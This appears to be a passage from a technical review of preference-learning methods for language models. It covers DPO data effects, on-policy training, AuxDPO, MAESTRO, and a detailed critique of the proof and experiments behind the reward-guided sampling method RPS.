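The quality of the preferred answers affects what a model learns more than the quality of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues sorted the answers to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different pairings. When the rejected answers were the worst available, improving the preferred answers from low quality to the best raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected answers while keeping the best preferred answers moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. A general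 reward model judged the quality, so the results concern common preferences. If the same holds for uncommon preferences, someone has to supply good answers that fit them.

### New answers from the model in training

In on-policy training, the current model writes new answers, a person or reward model labels them, and the model trains on the labeled answers before writing the next batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why this can need far less data than training on a fixed set of comparisons.

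The theory describes each answer by a list of numerical features. Its coverage number, $C$, is the smallest factor by which one must multiply the variation in the features of the sampling model's answers to match or exceed that of the ideal model's in every direction. A large $C$ means that the sampling model's answers vary much less than the ideal model's in at least one direction.

To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal model, a learner with fixed data needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far the starting model can be from the ideal one. With $C = 1000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 100,000 and 4,900. They leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so the figures only illustrate scaling and are not estimates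 for a real model. On-policy DPO can need fewer comparisons because the first batch moves the model closer to the ideal one. The model's next answers then vary more in the ways that matter, so it learns more from each later comparison.

However, every batch must still be large enough for the initial coverage, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. If the starting model almost never writes the kind of answer a user wants, on-policy training needs a very large first batch to find it. To avoid this, the paper also proposes drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed selection of prompts and answers that spreads over all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the requirement no longer depends on $C$, but somebody has to construct the selection for every prompt.

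Training on a model's own answers has produced gains of varying size. Kim and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several answers from the model, trained on the new pairs, then repeated the process. The model from the first round won 52.7% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the model from the second won 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. Pan and colleagues used the model's own answers as the rejected ones in 10% of the data. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain.

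These tests measure general approval, and the theory assumes that one reward describes everyone's preferences. If the labels reflect the majority's taste, on-policy training moves the model towards that taste faster. It may also reduce the variety of answers that other users need, because each batch comes from a model that has already moved towards the majority.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

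DPO can rank answers in the wrong order even when the data compares every answer. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with unlimited, correctly generated comparisons. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at zero, which gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, so no setting makes both more likely than they were at the start.

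Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO raises A relative to C, which requires a positive $\theta$. A positive $\theta$ also lowers B. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ ends near 0.1, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The model favours A, the second-best answer, and its average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.968. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B instead, $\theta$ ends near -0.05, B becomes the most likely answer, and the average reward rises to 1.017.

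The point at which the result flips follows from the slope of the loss at $\theta = 0$. Writing $n_{AC}$ for the number of comparisons between A and C, and likewise for the other pairs, training moves in the wrong direction when

$$n_{AC} > 2\,n_{AB} + 1.65\,n_{BC}.$$

If the other two pairs are compared equally often, A and C must be compared more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions doesn't change the result.

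Unequal counts do this damage only because the model has too few adjustable numbers. If it could set each answer's probability separately, it would match all three comparisons at once, and with unlimited data the proportions of the three would not matter. A language model has billions of weights but far more possible answers, so it cannot set each probability separately either. Chang and colleagues found that models tend to make text more formal when a user asks only for harder text. This kind of link between attributes could cause such a reversal, but whether it does in practice is an open question.

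Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for every answer in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the model's weights cannot express, and a penalty restricts them to that part. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. In history, DPO lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

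The improvement is large, but an exam with correct answers does not measure how well a model serves uncommon preferences. The improvement also does not show that pair counts caused DPO's losses. A more direct test would keep the answers in a real dataset fixed and vary only how often each pair appears.

### Users who disagree

Even a model with unlimited capacity and perfectly balanced data has to average users' preferences if the labels do not identify who gave them. If two of Wang and colleagues' three users prefer the bare list of synonyms and the third prefers the longer answer, the list wins two thirds of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list's reward is then higher by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A single reward cannot also represent the third user's opposite ranking.

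DPO then amplifies the majority's advantage. Minimizing its loss multiplies the ratio of the list's probability to the longer answer's by $2^{1/\beta}$. If the two answers started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio becomes 1,024 to 1, and the third user's answer has a probability of about 0.1%. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 make the ratio even larger. SFT on the winning answers would give probabilities of two thirds and one third, matching the votes. DPO would do the same only if $\beta$ were 1.

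These are the optima for two isolated answers, and stopping training early leaves a smaller imbalance. SFT's advantage disappears if the program always returns the most probable answer, because all three users then receive the list.

More labels from the same population would only make the estimate of the two-to-one split more precise. The model needs information about which user it is serving, and DPA's preference weights provide some of it. But the weights cover only the attributes that the reward model rates, so the model still averages the preferences of users who disagree about anything else.

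### Weights that training neglects

When the prompt includes preference weights, training still minimises an average loss, but now over the preference vectors that the program samples. A vector that it rarely samples therefore has little influence on the model.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) proves that training on the average can favour a model that serves hard preferences worse. Suppose that 10% of the preferences drawn for training are hard to serve. One model scores 4 on the easy preferences and 1 on the hard ones, while another scores 3 and 2. Training favours the first because its average is higher, 3.7 against 2.9. With these scores, it would favour the second only if hard preferences made up more than half of the draws. The argument applies only where serving one set of preferences better means serving the other worse, so there is no conflict if a single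 model can score 4 on the easy preferences and 2 on the hard ones.

DPA's positive angles are an extreme case, because the program never draws them, so they contribute nothing to the average. The program draws evenly from the range it does cover, but Lee and colleagues found that no fixed distribution suits every pair of objectives. They trained models on weights concentrated either near the middle of the range, where both objectives count, or near the ends, where one dominates. Weights near the middle worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, they left the model with hardly any range of trade-offs, and weights near the ends restored that range.

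Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. The prompt describes each objective and states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The weights are never negative and sum to one, so this example is the preference vector (0.8, 0.2), which is 14° from pure harmlessness. The model writes an answer, a separate reward model scores it on each objective, and reinforcement learning trains the model to increase the weighted sum of the scores.

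The program draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter, $\alpha_i$, for each objective, and a larger $\alpha_i$ makes heavy weights on that objective more common. All the parameters start at 1, which makes every combination equally likely. In each round, the program draws eight sets of weights, scores one answer for each, and updates the parameters:

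$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, usually 0.1, and $g_i$ estimates how the score changes with the logarithm of the weight on objective $i$. If answers score worse when that weight is large, $g_i$ is negative, $\alpha_i$ grows, and the program draws large weights on that objective more often. For this update, the program replaces each raw reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger raw rewards does not dominate. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution.

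Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with several other methods, all using Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train one model per objective and blend the models' weights to suit each user. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired reward levels in the prompt and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning. Panacea feeds the preference into layers added to a single model and draws preferences from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues tested eleven evenly spaced sets of weights on the objectives and recorded the lowest weighted score. The first two columns of scores come from BeaverTails, a set of prompts that are often harmful, and the third comes from summaries of Reddit posts. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

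| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Brief–faithful summaries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | -0.282 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | -0.184 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | -0.274 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | -0.618 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | -0.049 | -0.244 | 20.12 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO beat the best alternative by 0.353 and 0.419 at the worst-served weights. Its average lead over all eleven sets of weights was smaller. It averaged 1.320 against 1.124 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 1.505 against 1.232 for humour and helpfulness. Training a separate model for each set took 101.94 GPU hours, more than eleven times as long as MAESTRO, and produced trade-offs that were no better. MAESTRO takes less time largely because it trains one model in a single pass over the data.

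MAESTRO did not improve the worst case for summaries, for a reason that fits Lee and colleagues' explanation. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two answers in the same order only 26% of the time, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. For summaries, the reward models agreed about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Because the objectives conflicted little, extra training had few hard trade-offs to improve.

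The comparison in the table cannot show that the changing distribution caused the gains, because the methods differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by running MAESTRO's training with three fixed distributions. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the full method matched or beat all three. Its advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humour and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that concentrated on the middle was the best of the three for the first pair and the worst for the second. This is good evidence that the choice of training weights can leave a gap and that shifting training toward that gap can narrow it. Lee and colleagues present the results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

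Another problem is that MAESTRO identifies hard preferences by finding weights with low scores, but scores under different weights are not comparable. A low score may mean that the model has had too little training under those weights, or that no answer could score much higher. Using ranks corrects for the scale of each reward but does not distinguish between these two explanations. A better guide would be the difference between the model's score and the best achievable score for the same weights, but measuring it would require training a separate model for each set of weights.

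Flawed reward models can also misdirect training. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Reward models not used in training penalised the same refusals. MAESTRO still scored higher than the other methods under these reward models, but more training in a neglected region helps only if the reward model reflects what users there want.

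Xu and colleagues apply a similar worst-case idea to ordinary comparisons in their distributionally robust DPO, a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They minimise the loss under the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the training data, rather than the average loss on that data. One version gives pairs with a high loss exponentially more weight. The other penalises models whose loss changes sharply when the data changes slightly. Both did better than ordinary DPO when the test preferences differed from those in training. The reweighting adds little computation, since it uses losses that training computes anyway.

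In the three-user case, such reweighting, with each comparison's weight proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$, makes the third user's comparisons count for more because the model predicts them less well. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal ratio between the two answers falls from 1,024 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which raises the probability of the third user's preferred answer from 0.1% to 3%. The user would still rarely see that answer. Reweighting also cannot add a missing answer to the data, and it gives extra weight to labelling mistakes, which tend to have a high loss too.

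Serving new preferences does not always require extra training. Lee and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed only the instructions in its prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. The model covered most of the range of trade-offs, four to five times as much as the original model with the same prompts. It had learned to follow stated weights even for an objective it had never trained on, although both pairs included helpfulness.

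## How does sampling from neighbouring preferences work, and does its proof hold?

RPS needs a model that responds to preference weights in its prompt, but the model doesn't have to handle every set of weights well. If a model handles 45° badly and 20° better, an answer written for 20° may suit a user at 45° better than one written for 45°, and RPS depends on this possibility. Mao and colleagues offer a proof that RPS beats drawing the same number of answers at the target preference, but the proof has a gap, and closing it requires stronger assumptions than they state.

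### The algorithm

The inputs are a prompt $x$, the target preference $\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}$, a number of answers $k$ and a maximum angle $\theta_{\max}$. The program first generates candidate directions within $\theta_{\max}$ of the target. It measures each one's distance from the target as $\arccos(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{target}})$ and keeps the $k$ closest. It then prompts the model once for each of these neighbours, which gives $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$. The reward model rates them all, and the program returns the answer with the highest target score:

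$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\ \mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}^\top \mathbf{r}(x, y_i).$$

The weights appear in the system prompt as whole numbers up to 100. A 45° target becomes 71 for helpfulness and 71 for verbosity, and a neighbour at 20° becomes 94 for helpfulness and 34 for verbosity. Mao and colleagues adapted the wording from DPA but shortened the first sentence. In the prompt that Wang recommends for the released model, that sentence also asks for respect, honesty and harmlessness.

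Here is how one run might go for a user at 45°, with invented ratings:

| Neighbour | Weights in the prompt (helpfulness, verbosity) | Ratings of the answer (helpfulness, verbosity) | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 94, 34 | 85, 50 | 95.5 |
| 32° | 85, 53 | 76, 52 | 90.5 |
| 41° | 75, 66 | 72, 54 | 89.1 |
| 53° | 60, 80 | 66, 58 | 87.7 |
| 68° | 37, 93 | 54, 67 | 85.6 |

RPS returns the answer written for 20°. Mao and colleagues call the last step "consensus selection", but it picks the single best of the five answers, however poor the other four are.

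RPS can outperform best-of-5 at the target only if the model's answers change with the weights in its prompt. Otherwise, both methods draw from the same distribution.

The two methods also take about the same time. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 answers with each, from 100 prompts and two target preferences, and report 4.6702 hours for both. Such an exact match is surprising when the two runs produced different texts, but there is no reason to expect a large difference, because RPS adds only the choice of directions, which takes less than a millisecond.

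Mao and colleagues used $k = 5$ and $\theta_{\max} = 30°$ in their main tests. They chose 30° after pilot runs because smaller angles gave too little variety and larger ones risked answers too far from what the user wanted.

The paper does not specify how the program draws the candidate directions, which affects how much RPS differs from best-of-5. Suppose it draws 50 directions evenly within 30° of the target and keeps the five closest. The farthest of the five will be only about 3° from the target on average, so RPS will be almost the same as best-of-5. If it draws just five and keeps them all, the farthest will be about 25° away on average, but the step that selects the closest will have no effect. This second reading better fits the description of the experiments, in which RPS samples five directions within the limit.

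It is also unclear whether the target itself can be one of the five directions, and whether the program draws new directions for each prompt. The algorithm does not favour the side where the model was trained, so a user at 45° may get an answer written for 70°.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares the expected target score of the answer that RPS returns with that of best-of-$k$ at the target. Let $Y_0$ be an answer written for the target preference and $Y_i$ an answer written for the neighbour $\mathbf{v}_i$. The first has the target score $S_0 = \mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}^\top \mathbf{r}(x, Y_0)$. The second has two scores that matter here:

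$$S_i = \mathbf{v}_i^\top \mathbf{r}(x, Y_i), \qquad T_i = \mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}^\top \mathbf{r}(x, Y_i).$$

$S_i$ is its own score, under the weights in its prompt, and $T_i$ is its target score, which RPS uses to choose.

Mao and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that for every possible score $t$,

$$P(S_i \geq t) \geq P(S_0 \geq t),$$

with a strict inequality for some $t$ and at least one neighbour. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Wherever one sets the bar, an answer from the neighbour is at least as likely to clear it as an answer from the target. The justification is that the model has had more training near the neighbour.

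The second assumption, which they call local consistency, is that scores change smoothly with the angle. Let $\Delta_i(y)$ be the number of points by which the score of an answer $y$ changes when the weights turn from neighbour $i$'s to the target's. For any answer and any neighbour at a small enough angle $\alpha_i$ from the target, measured in radians,

$$|\Delta_i(y)| \leq L\,\alpha_i$$

for some constant $L$. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Mao and colleagues call both conditions mild.

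From these assumptions they conclude that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(T_1, \dots, T_k)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_0^{(1)}, \dots, S_0^{(k)})\right],$$

where the right-hand side has $k$ independent draws at the target. The inequality is strict if at least one neighbour strictly dominates and the smoothness bound is "non-degenerate", a term they leave undefined.

The proof works with distribution functions. Let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that an answer from neighbour $i$ scores at most $t$, and $F(t)$ the same probability for an answer from the target. The best of $k$ answers scores at most $t$ only if all of them do. Because the draws are independent, one can multiply their probabilities:

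$$P(\text{best RPS score} \leq t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} F_i(t), \qquad P(\text{best baseline score} \leq t) = F(t)^k.$$

If every $F_i(t)$ is at most $F(t)$, the first product is at most the second. For example, suppose an answer from any neighbour falls short of some bar with probability 0.4, and an answer from the target does so with probability 0.5. Then the answers from five neighbours all fall short with probability $0.4^5 \approx 0.010$, while five answers from the target all fall short with probability $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$. The last step uses the fact that the mean of a non-negative score equals $\int_0^\infty (1 - F(t))\,dt$, so a distribution function that is lower everywhere gives a higher mean.

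Every step of the proof is correct if $F_i$ describes target scores, because RPS selects by target score. But the first assumption is about the neighbours' own scores. The proof needs $T_i$ to dominate $S_0$, and Mao and colleagues assume only that $S_i$ does. They rely on local consistency to show that $T_i$ does too, but this does not follow in general.

The version in the main text has another gap, because it assumes only that the neighbours' average score is higher, which does not guarantee a higher best-of-5 score. Suppose that answers sampled from a neighbouring preference always score 60 on the target preference, while answers sampled from the target preference itself score 50 or 65 with equal probability. The neighbour's average is higher, at 60 against 57.5, but the best of five draws from the target averages 64.5, because at least one of them almost always scores 65. The best of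 five under RPS is only 60. The formal version in the appendix avoids this problem by assuming dominance.

### A case where the assumptions hold and RPS loses

Take a target of 45° and a neighbour at 20°. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each prompt always yields answers with the same ratings. The target prompt yields 70 for helpfulness and 55 for verbosity, a target score of 88.4. The neighbour's prompt yields 90 and 20. Under the neighbour's weights this answer scores

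$$0.940 \times 90 + 0.342 \times 20 = 91.4,$$

so the neighbour dominates, as the first assumption requires. Under the user's weights, however, it scores only $0.707 \times (90 + 20) = 77.8$. RPS returns an answer that scores 10.6 points below the one it was supposed to beat.

Using more neighbours does not help if they all produce this answer. With five such neighbours between 18° and 22°, the answer scores between 90.9 and 91.8 under their own preferences, so all five satisfy the first assumption. RPS still returns an answer that scores 77.8 under the target preference.

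The second assumption also holds. Mao and colleagues show that it follows if the reward vector's length never exceeds some limit $R$, because the score then changes by at most $2R\sin(\alpha_i/2)$. With two ratings between 0 and 100, $R$ is about 141, so at 25° the score can change by at most 61.2 points. The neighbour's answer lost only 13.6 points when the weights changed. The assumption is therefore always true for ratings on a fixed scale, but it doesn't keep the change small enough for the proof.

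RPS wins if the neighbour's prompt instead yields an answer rated 85 and 50, which scores 97.0 under the neighbour's weights and 95.5 under the user's. In both cases the neighbour's answer is ahead under the neighbour's own weights, so the stated assumptions do not distinguish the case where RPS wins from the one where it fails.

A neighbour can dominate even when it produces the same answer. For example, the bare list of synonyms in Wang's documentation has ratings of 68.99 and 35.85, which give it a score of 74.1 at 45° and 77.1 at 20°. A model that wrote this list regardless of the weights would satisfy the first assumption with strict inequality, but RPS and the baseline would both return that list.

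The reason is geometric. If a reward vector has length $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$ and points at the angle $\varphi$, its score at angle $\theta$ is

$$\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\cos(\theta - \varphi).$$

For the list, $\varphi$ is about 27.5°. Its score rises as the weights turn from 45° towards that angle, though the text hasn't changed. A higher own score can therefore come from neighbouring weights that happen to suit the answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the model was trained at those weights.

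### Stronger assumptions that repair the proof

One repair is to require the neighbours to win by more than the smoothness error. Let $e_i$ be the most that an answer's score can fall when the weights change from $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the target. Then $T_i \geq S_i - e_i$, and the proof works if

$$P(S_i - e_i \geq t) \geq P(S_0 \geq t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This condition is hard to meet. With the general bound of 61.2 points, the neighbour at 20° would need an own score of 149.6 to be guaranteed to beat 88.4. The highest possible score there is 128.2, for an answer rated 100 on both attributes, so the repaired theorem cannot apply to this pair.

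A tighter bound helps somewhat. When the weights turn from 20° to 45°, an answer's score can fall by at most 23.3 points, which happens if the answer is rated 100 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. The neighbour's answer then needs to score about 112 under the neighbour's own weights. The answer rated 85 and 50 scores only 97.0, so the theorem would not cover it, even though RPS wins with it.

Closer neighbours have a smaller error to overcome. At 40°, the largest fall is 5.9 points, and an own score of about 94.3 is enough. But a model is unlikely to answer very differently when its weights change from 71 and 71 to 77 and 64, so closer neighbours are also less likely to have a large advantage.

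Another repair is to assume that the neighbours dominate under the target score itself:

$$P(T_i \geq t) \geq P(S_0 \geq t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The multiplication then proves the theorem without local consistency, but it nearly assumes the conclusion. With $k = 1$, the assumption is already that an answer from the neighbour tends to suit the user better than an answer from the target, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. For larger $k$, the proof adds only that the best of several better draws is also better.

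Not every neighbour has to be better, though. Since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} F_i(t) \leq \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i(t)\right)^{k}.$$

It is therefore enough for the average of the neighbours' distribution functions to be no higher than the target's at any score. Suppose that an answer either satisfies the user or doesn't, and that one neighbour succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, so that their average equals the target's success rate of 50%. One answer from each neighbour gives a 91% chance of at least one success, against 75% for two draws at the target, and this gain comes entirely from the variety among the neighbours.

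This advantage depends on using each neighbour once. If the program picks one of the two neighbours at random for each draw, each draw has a 50% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success falls back to 75%. A fixed, evenly spread set of directions can therefore do better than independent random ones, which is another reason the missing description of how directions are drawn matters.

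### How similar are neighbouring scores?

If neighbouring scores were nearly identical in practice, the gap in the proof would do little harm. Mao and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer2, the successor to the HelpSteer dataset. They kept the ratings of each answer, turned its preference vector by 5° or 10°, and correlated the scores before and after:

| Model | Correlation at 5° | Correlation at 10° |
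|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, which match the appendix at 5° but not at 10°.

Neither version reports a test at 30°, although Mao and colleagues take the results as support for the whole range that RPS uses. If directions are spread evenly within 30° of the target, two thirds lie more than 10° away. The shortfall from a perfect correlation grew about fourfold between 5° and 10°, as it would if it grew with the square of the angle. If that pattern continued, correlations at 30° would be roughly 0.4 to 0.65. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that the assumption is most doubtful in the untested range.

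Even a high correlation would not close the gap, because correlation ignores constant differences. If every answer lost 13.6 points when the weights changed, as in the counterexample, the correlation would be 1 and RPS could still lose. A more useful measure would compare the number of points answers lose between a neighbour's weights and the target's with the size of the neighbour's lead.

A simpler test would skip the neighbours' own scores and compare the distribution of $T_i$ with that of $S_0$ for each neighbour, before any selection. This would directly test the assumption the proof needs, using values that are already computed: RPS computes $T_i$ for every candidate, and the baseline computes $S_0$.

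### Does the gain grow with more neighbours?

Mao and colleagues add a corollary that the advantage of RPS over the baseline grows as the neighbours' answers get better and as $k$ increases. The first claim is right if "better" means higher target scores. Replacing each neighbour's distribution with one that dominates it can only raise the expected best score, and it does not change the baseline.

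The second part is false in general. Take answers that either pass, with a score of 1, or fail, with a score of 0. Those from the neighbours pass with probability 0.6 and those from the target with probability 0.5. The expected best score is then the chance that at least one answer passes:

| $k$ | RPS | Best-of-$k$ at the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.750 | 0.090 |
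| 3 | 0.936 | 0.875 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.938 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.021 |

The neighbours satisfy even the strong version of the first assumption, but the advantage shrinks from the start. With enough draws, both methods almost always find an answer that passes.

Mao and colleagues argue that each extra answer from a neighbouring preference improves the RPS pool more than an extra draw improves the baseline, because it comes from a better distribution. They overlook that the RPS pool already contains a better answer, which leaves less room for improvement. In the table, the second answer adds 0.24 to the RPS score and 0.25 to the baseline score.

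The result differs for other distributions. If neighbours' answers score 0 or 12 with equal probability and the target's score 0 or 10, the difference grows from 1.0 with one draw to 1.9 with five. If every neighbour's scores are the target's scores plus two points, the difference is two points for any $k$. Whether more neighbours increase the advantage therefore depends on the upper ends of the two distributions. The advantage grows in the first example because the neighbours can produce an answer that the target prompt never does.

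In the tests by Mao and colleagues, win rates mostly rose between three and five neighbours, but win rates cannot answer this question. In the pass/fail example, RPS wins 60% of the comparisons that are not ties when $k = 1$ and 76% when $k = 5$, while its advantage in expected score falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Nearly all comparisons at $k = 5$ are ties, and in most of the rest only RPS finds a passing answer. If ties count as half a win, the win rate instead falls from 55% to 51%.

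### More than two attributes

With two attributes, a target preference has neighbours on only two sides. With more, the number of possible directions grows quickly, and one might fear that RPS would need an enormous number of answers to explore them. Mao and colleagues give a construction that needs only $2(d-1)$ neighbours for $d$ attributes. Take $d-1$ unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_i$ at right angles to the target and to one another, choose a small angle $\varepsilon$, and turn the target by that angle towards and away from each of them:

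$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\pm} = \cos(\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}} \pm \sin(\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{u}_i.$$

Suppose the attributes are helpfulness, verbosity and complexity, and the user cares only about helpfulness, so the target is (1, 0, 0). With $\varepsilon = 20°$, the four neighbours are (0.94, 0.34, 0), (0.94, -0.34, 0), (0.94, 0, 0.34) and (0.94, 0, -0.34). The first two represent preferences for slightly more or less verbosity, and the last two for slightly more or less complexity. RPS uses a reward model with ten outputs, and a preference over all ten would need 18 neighbours.

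Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is purely geometric and does not make the neighbours any better than the target. They expect better neighbours because these lie closer to the training preferences, but at most one neighbour in each pair can be closer than the target to a training direction $\mathbf{m}$ that is less than 90° from the target. This is because the pair's average dot product with $\mathbf{m}$ is $\cos(\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}^\top\mathbf{m}$, which is smaller than the target's own. For example, with two attributes, a target at 45° and $\varepsilon = 25°$, the neighbours are at 20° and 70°, so the first is closer to pure helpfulness than the target is and the second is farther away.

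The smoothness bound also weakens as attributes are added, unless the maximum length of the reward vector stays the same. With ten attributes rated from 0 to 100, that length is 316, and the bound at 25° is 137 points, up from 61 with two attributes. Mao and colleagues tested RPS only with helpfulness and verbosity, and they leave open how $k$ should grow with the number of attributes.

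## What did the tests find for models trained by DPA, DPO and SFT?

The proof does not show that neighbouring preferences yield better answers for the user, so the case for RPS depends on its tests. Mao and colleagues tested three models on three sets of prompts, and in all nine combinations their main judge preferred the RPS answers to the baseline's more than half the time. The advantage was large in a few combinations and close to zero in others, and a second judge found an advantage only about half as large.

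Each model has about seven billion weights. DPA-v1-Mistral-7B, which Wang and colleagues released, represents DPA, Zephyr-7B-beta represents DPO, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 represents SFT. All three date from 2023 or early 2024, so the tests are not direct evidence about current models. The prompts come from the test portion of UltraFeedback (2,000) and the validation portions of HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518).

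Mao and colleagues ran every prompt at eight target preferences, from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°. RPS used five neighbours within 30° of the target, and the baseline was best-of-5 at the target itself. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then compared the answers the two methods selected, shown in random order. Mao and colleagues gave it the user's two weights and told it that a false or unsafe answer should lose, however well its length suited the user. The tests covered three models, for a total of 72,504 comparisons.

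### Win rates by model and dataset

These are the percentages of comparisons that RPS won at the two ends of the range, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

| Model | UltraFeedback, 10° | UltraFeedback, 45° | HelpSteer, 10° | HelpSteer, 45° | HelpSteer2, 10° | HelpSteer2, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 55.1 | 69.1 | 56.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| DPO | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
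| SFT | 51.8 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 94.3 |

The win rate of "up to 69%" in Mao and colleagues' abstract is the DPA model's best result, on UltraFeedback at 45°. The highest win rate in the study was 94.3%, for the SFT model on HelpSteer2 at the same angle. On that dataset, the SFT model's win rate was also 83.2% at 40° and 71.3% at 35°. The abstract therefore understates the highest win rate, but 69% is still far above the average of 57.4% across all 72 combinations of model, dataset and angle.

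The DPA model's win rate rose with the angle on all three datasets, except for a dip to 53.4% at 20° on UltraFeedback. The other two models did not show this pattern on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate there peaked at 52.8% at 25° and then fell, while SFT's stayed between 51.7% and 52.4%.

A 94.3% win rate is extreme. If a judge always agreed with the scorer and no two answers tied, the best of $m$ draws at the target would beat the best of five with probability $m/(m+5)$. The baseline would then have to draw 11 answers to win 69.1% of the time against its five-answer version, and 83 to win 94.3% of the time. If the judge sometimes disagrees with the scorer, the implied advantage is even larger.

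Something unusual must therefore have happened with the SFT model on HelpSteer2. The same model at the same angle had a win rate of only 59.8% on HelpSteer, the dataset's predecessor. Mao and colleagues suggest that RPS guides models not trained to follow preferences, but that explanation would apply equally to the other two datasets.

### Which gains exceed the sampling error?

Small gains can arise by chance from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. If neither method is better, 95% of observed win rates over $n$ independent comparisons should fall within

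$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

of 50%. This is 2.2 percentage points for UltraFeedback, 4.4 for HelpSteer and 4.3 for HelpSteer2. All 24 of the DPA model's win rates clear these margins, as do 16 of the SFT model's.

Taken one at a time, only five of the DPO model's 24 win rates are large enough to distinguish from no effect. They are the UltraFeedback results at 20°, 25° and 30°, which range from 52.3% to 52.8%, and the 54.5% at 45° on each HelpSteer dataset.

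The 24 results are stronger evidence together than individually, because all of them are above 50%. The eight DPO results on UltraFeedback average 52.1%. The margin of error for that average would be 0.8 points if the results were independent, but they share the same prompts, so the true margin is between 0.8 and 2.2 points. GPT-4o-mini probably does choose the DPO model's RPS answers slightly more than half the time, by around two points on UltraFeedback and three or four on the HelpSteer datasets.

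Mao and colleagues report neither the number of ties nor how they counted them. If they left out many ties, the margins would be wider. If they left out 30% of the HelpSteer comparisons as ties, 352 would remain and the margin would grow from 4.4 to 5.2 points, which would cover every DPO result on that dataset.

### GPT-4o-mini, Claude and human raters

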